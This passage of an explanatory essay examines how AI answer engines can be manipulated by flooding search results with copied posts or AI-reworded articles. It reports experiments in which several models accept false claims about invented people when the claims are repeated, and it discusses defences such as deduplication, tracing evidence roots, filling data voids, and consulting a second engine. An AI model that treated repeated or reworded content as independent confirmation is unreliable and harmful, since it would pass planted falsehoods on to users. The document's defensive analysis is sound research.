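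These defences count passages, which are cheap to copy. The Chinese vendor that Liu and colleagues hired charged about a dollar per post. At that price, a manipulator could outnumber seven honest pages with eight posts for less than $10, provided the engine retrieved them all. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one person outvotes everyone else by pretending to be many people.

Ordinary news also contains many copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that at least 18.9% were nearly identical to an article from another outlet. The paper also classified 150 pairs of matching articles. In 52 pairs both outlets had used the same news agency's story, in 40 they had the same owner, and in 22 they had licensed the same material. Another 27 weren't really copies.

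Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat copies as confirmation by giving four models reports about invented people and asking whether the claims were true. The table shows how often each model accepted a false claim.

| | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share a source | Three different wordings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
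| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since the reports were their only evidence. Llama and phi4, both small models, largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it fully into account, but without a note it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings. A manipulator can easily produce such rewordings with a language model.

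The researchers then showed the models only one report from each group of copies. In a test with real news articles into which they had inserted claims, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims without this defence. With it, phi4 accepted 9% of those spread through copies and 14% of those spread through AI rewrites. The share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

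Comparing the wording caught none of the AI rewrites, so the researchers instead checked whether an article mentioned people, places or organisations missing from the original, which rewrites seldom do. This check worked less well when the rewrites contained invented details, and phi4 then accepted 34% of the false claims. The check also recognised only 17% of real articles that had reused another article's source in the ordinary way. It would not detect outlets that agree on a lie without copying one another.

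To judge properly whether sources are independent, an engine has to identify where each one got its information. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs an AI evaluator to "trace the EVIDENCE ROOT, not the outlet". Separate interviews, measurements or datasets count as separate roots, while an article that summarises other reports adds none. If five review sites recommend a water filter because of the manufacturer's test, they provide one piece of evidence, and a consumer group that runs its own test provides a second.

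Independent sources need separate owners as well as separate evidence. Someone who owns two newspapers could order both to leave something out, even if each sent its own reporters to the event. Newspapers with different owners may still both print the same Reuters story. The twenty Pravda sites that repeated the Belgian radio station's story about Zelensky's phone call failed both tests, because one network ran them all and they relied on a single article. The tests are harder to apply when owners hide behind front companies or reporters don't name their sources.

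### Filling data voids

No method of combining sources works if none of them are reliable. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Publishing reliable pages should therefore help. Fact-checks can improve answers as soon as engines retrieve them, well before models are trained on them.

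Publishers can fill some voids in advance. Guerra and colleagues describe several kinds, including old terms that reliable publishers have stopped using but people still search for. Another arises when people use different words for the same subject. In 2018, for example, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" initially produced separate sets of pages. A newspaper or public agency can write pages that use the old or alternative terms. But nobody could have written a correction about Jepp Hansen, the imaginary Danish pilot, before propagandists invented him. In such cases, fact-checkers can at best publish quickly.

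They also need to publish on sites that engines search. Guerra and colleagues' planted pages did better on established or indexed sites, and this probably applies to corrections too. A fact-check on a well-known news site may do more good than several on a new one. Even then, a single fact-check would be outnumbered by three false pages if the engine simply counted pages. If the engine detected that all three came from the same source, it could count them as one against one and then compare the evidence.

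### How engines can shrink the supply of sources

Reliable pages cost money to produce, and answer engines can take away the visits that pay for them. Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, models how publishers respond. Each publisher can leave its site open to engines' crawlers or block them. A publisher of quality q earns

if open: v(1 − e)q

if blocked: wq − c

Here e is the share of a page's value that engines keep without sending a visitor. Income per unit of quality is v with full search traffic and w from alternatives such as subscriptions and licences. Blocking has a fixed cost c.

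In Peyronnet's numerical example, v is 1, w is 0.6 and c is 0.3. If engines keep 72% of the value, a publisher of the highest quality, 1, earns 0.28 by staying open and 0.30 by blocking the crawlers, so it leaves. A publisher of quality 0.5 earns 0.14 by staying open and nothing by blocking them, so it stays. The best publishers leave first because they can earn more elsewhere. Those that remain have less money for new work, and Peyronnet assumes that they also shift towards material that goes out of date quickly. If engines keep more than about 74% of the value, publishers produce too little new content to replace what becomes outdated, and the supply shrinks towards zero.

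More competition between engines makes this worse, because an engine that sends more visitors to publishers bears the whole loss while all its rivals benefit from the better web. In this example, a single engine that cares about the long run would keep 54% of the value. That share rises to about 62% with two engines, 69% with five and 72% with 50. A greater variety of engines could therefore leave them with fewer good sources.

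The percentages depend on numbers that Peyronnet chose for illustration, and the model assumes that all the engines are the same size. But other research supports the idea that good publishers are leaving. Peyronnet cites a finding that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and Nature. All 21 blocked the crawler setting that lets Gemini use their pages.

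Google's AI summaries could still use those sites, because a publisher can keep its content out of them only by leaving Google Search entirely. Yet sites that blocked Gemini were also cited less often in the summaries than in ordinary search results, for unclear reasons. These publishers still produce journalism, so the evidence shows that some engines are losing access to good sources, but not yet that the sources are disappearing. Research that Peyronnet cites also found that large publishers lose traffic when they block AI engines.

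Peyronnet discusses seven remedies. An engine could promise to send publishers a minimum number of visitors, or leave full details behind a link. It could pay for each page it crawls, for new articles, or for each source's contribution to an answer. Publishers could bargain as a group, and regulators could make the terms that websites set for crawlers legally binding. Payments would keep more good publishers open, but each engine would still have a reason to take too much from a web that its rivals also pay for. Peyronnet therefore recommends combining payments with limits on how much engines keep.

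### Practical options

The easiest protection is to ask a second engine. Suppose each engine is wrong on 10 questions out of 100. If their errors are independent, the second engine is right on an average of nine of the ten questions that the first gets wrong, and the user can see from the disagreement that something is wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second engine is right on only 3.6 of the ten. Agreement between the engines also tells the user less when errors are correlated. Assuming that two wrong answers always match, an answer that both engines give has a 99% chance of being right with independent errors and 93% with correlated ones, compared with 90% for one engine alone.

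A disagreement between engines doesn't show which one is wrong, and the experiments with groups of models suggest that voting is a poor way to decide. The disagreement is more useful as a reason to check the evidence. A second engine helps most if it belongs to a different company and searches a different index. For some questions about governments, asking in another language may reveal more than changing engines, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the same slant in Chinese.

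Experts who spoke to NPR recommend checking primary sources, such as a laboratory's test results or an official record. Going directly to the evidence avoids the problem of copies, but it takes time, and readers seldom open even the links they are given. A primary source can also be dishonest. For example, a manufacturer's own test is the primary source for its claims about a filter, but the manufacturer may have made it up.

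Funding more reporting would give engines new evidence, which methods for combining existing pages cannot do. Because this would help users of every engine, each company has a reason to let its rivals pay. Governments could pay instead, but a government that funds journalism may gain influence over it, so many independent funders would be safer than one.

An open search index would let small companies and universities build engines without depending on Google or Microsoft. The European Union has been funding a project to create one, OpenWebSearch.eu, since 2022. Engines that shared an open index could still rank pages in their own ways, so one owner would find it harder to slant everyone's answers. But if the index contained spam or lacked an important site, every engine using it would have the same problem. An open index would therefore protect people best as one of several.

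### Whether variety lets in worse sources

More variety can also mean lower quality. Grossman and colleagues looked up the credibility ratings of sources that the three systems cited for questions about American politicians. The share with questionable ratings was 10.6% for ordinary Google search, 11.4% for AI summaries and 15.0% for Gemini, which cited a wider range of small sites and relied more on Grokipedia and the fan site Fandom. Ratings were available for only about half of the sources.

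Less popular sources aren't necessarily worse, though, and an engine can cite different sites from Google and still be selective. Chen and colleagues found that 65% of Claude's sources for questions about consumer electronics were independent media and review sites, compared with 41% of Google's. Social media and other user posts made up 1% of Claude's sources for these questions and 34% of Google's.

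The same objection applies to the engines. Suppose one well-run engine repeats a false claim 2% of the time, and ten weaker engines each do so 10% of the time. Dividing the public among the ten would mislead five times as many people on average. If false claims from outsiders were the only danger, most people would be better off with the well-run engine.

If everyone used one answer engine, its owner could insert a false claim that would reach every user. If the owner of one of ten equally popular engines did the same, the claim would reach a tenth of users. Variety doesn't reduce the average harm, because ten owners also mean ten chances that one is dishonest. But nine-tenths of the public would still get an honest answer and could expose the false one, unless a government ordered all ten owners to insert the same claim.
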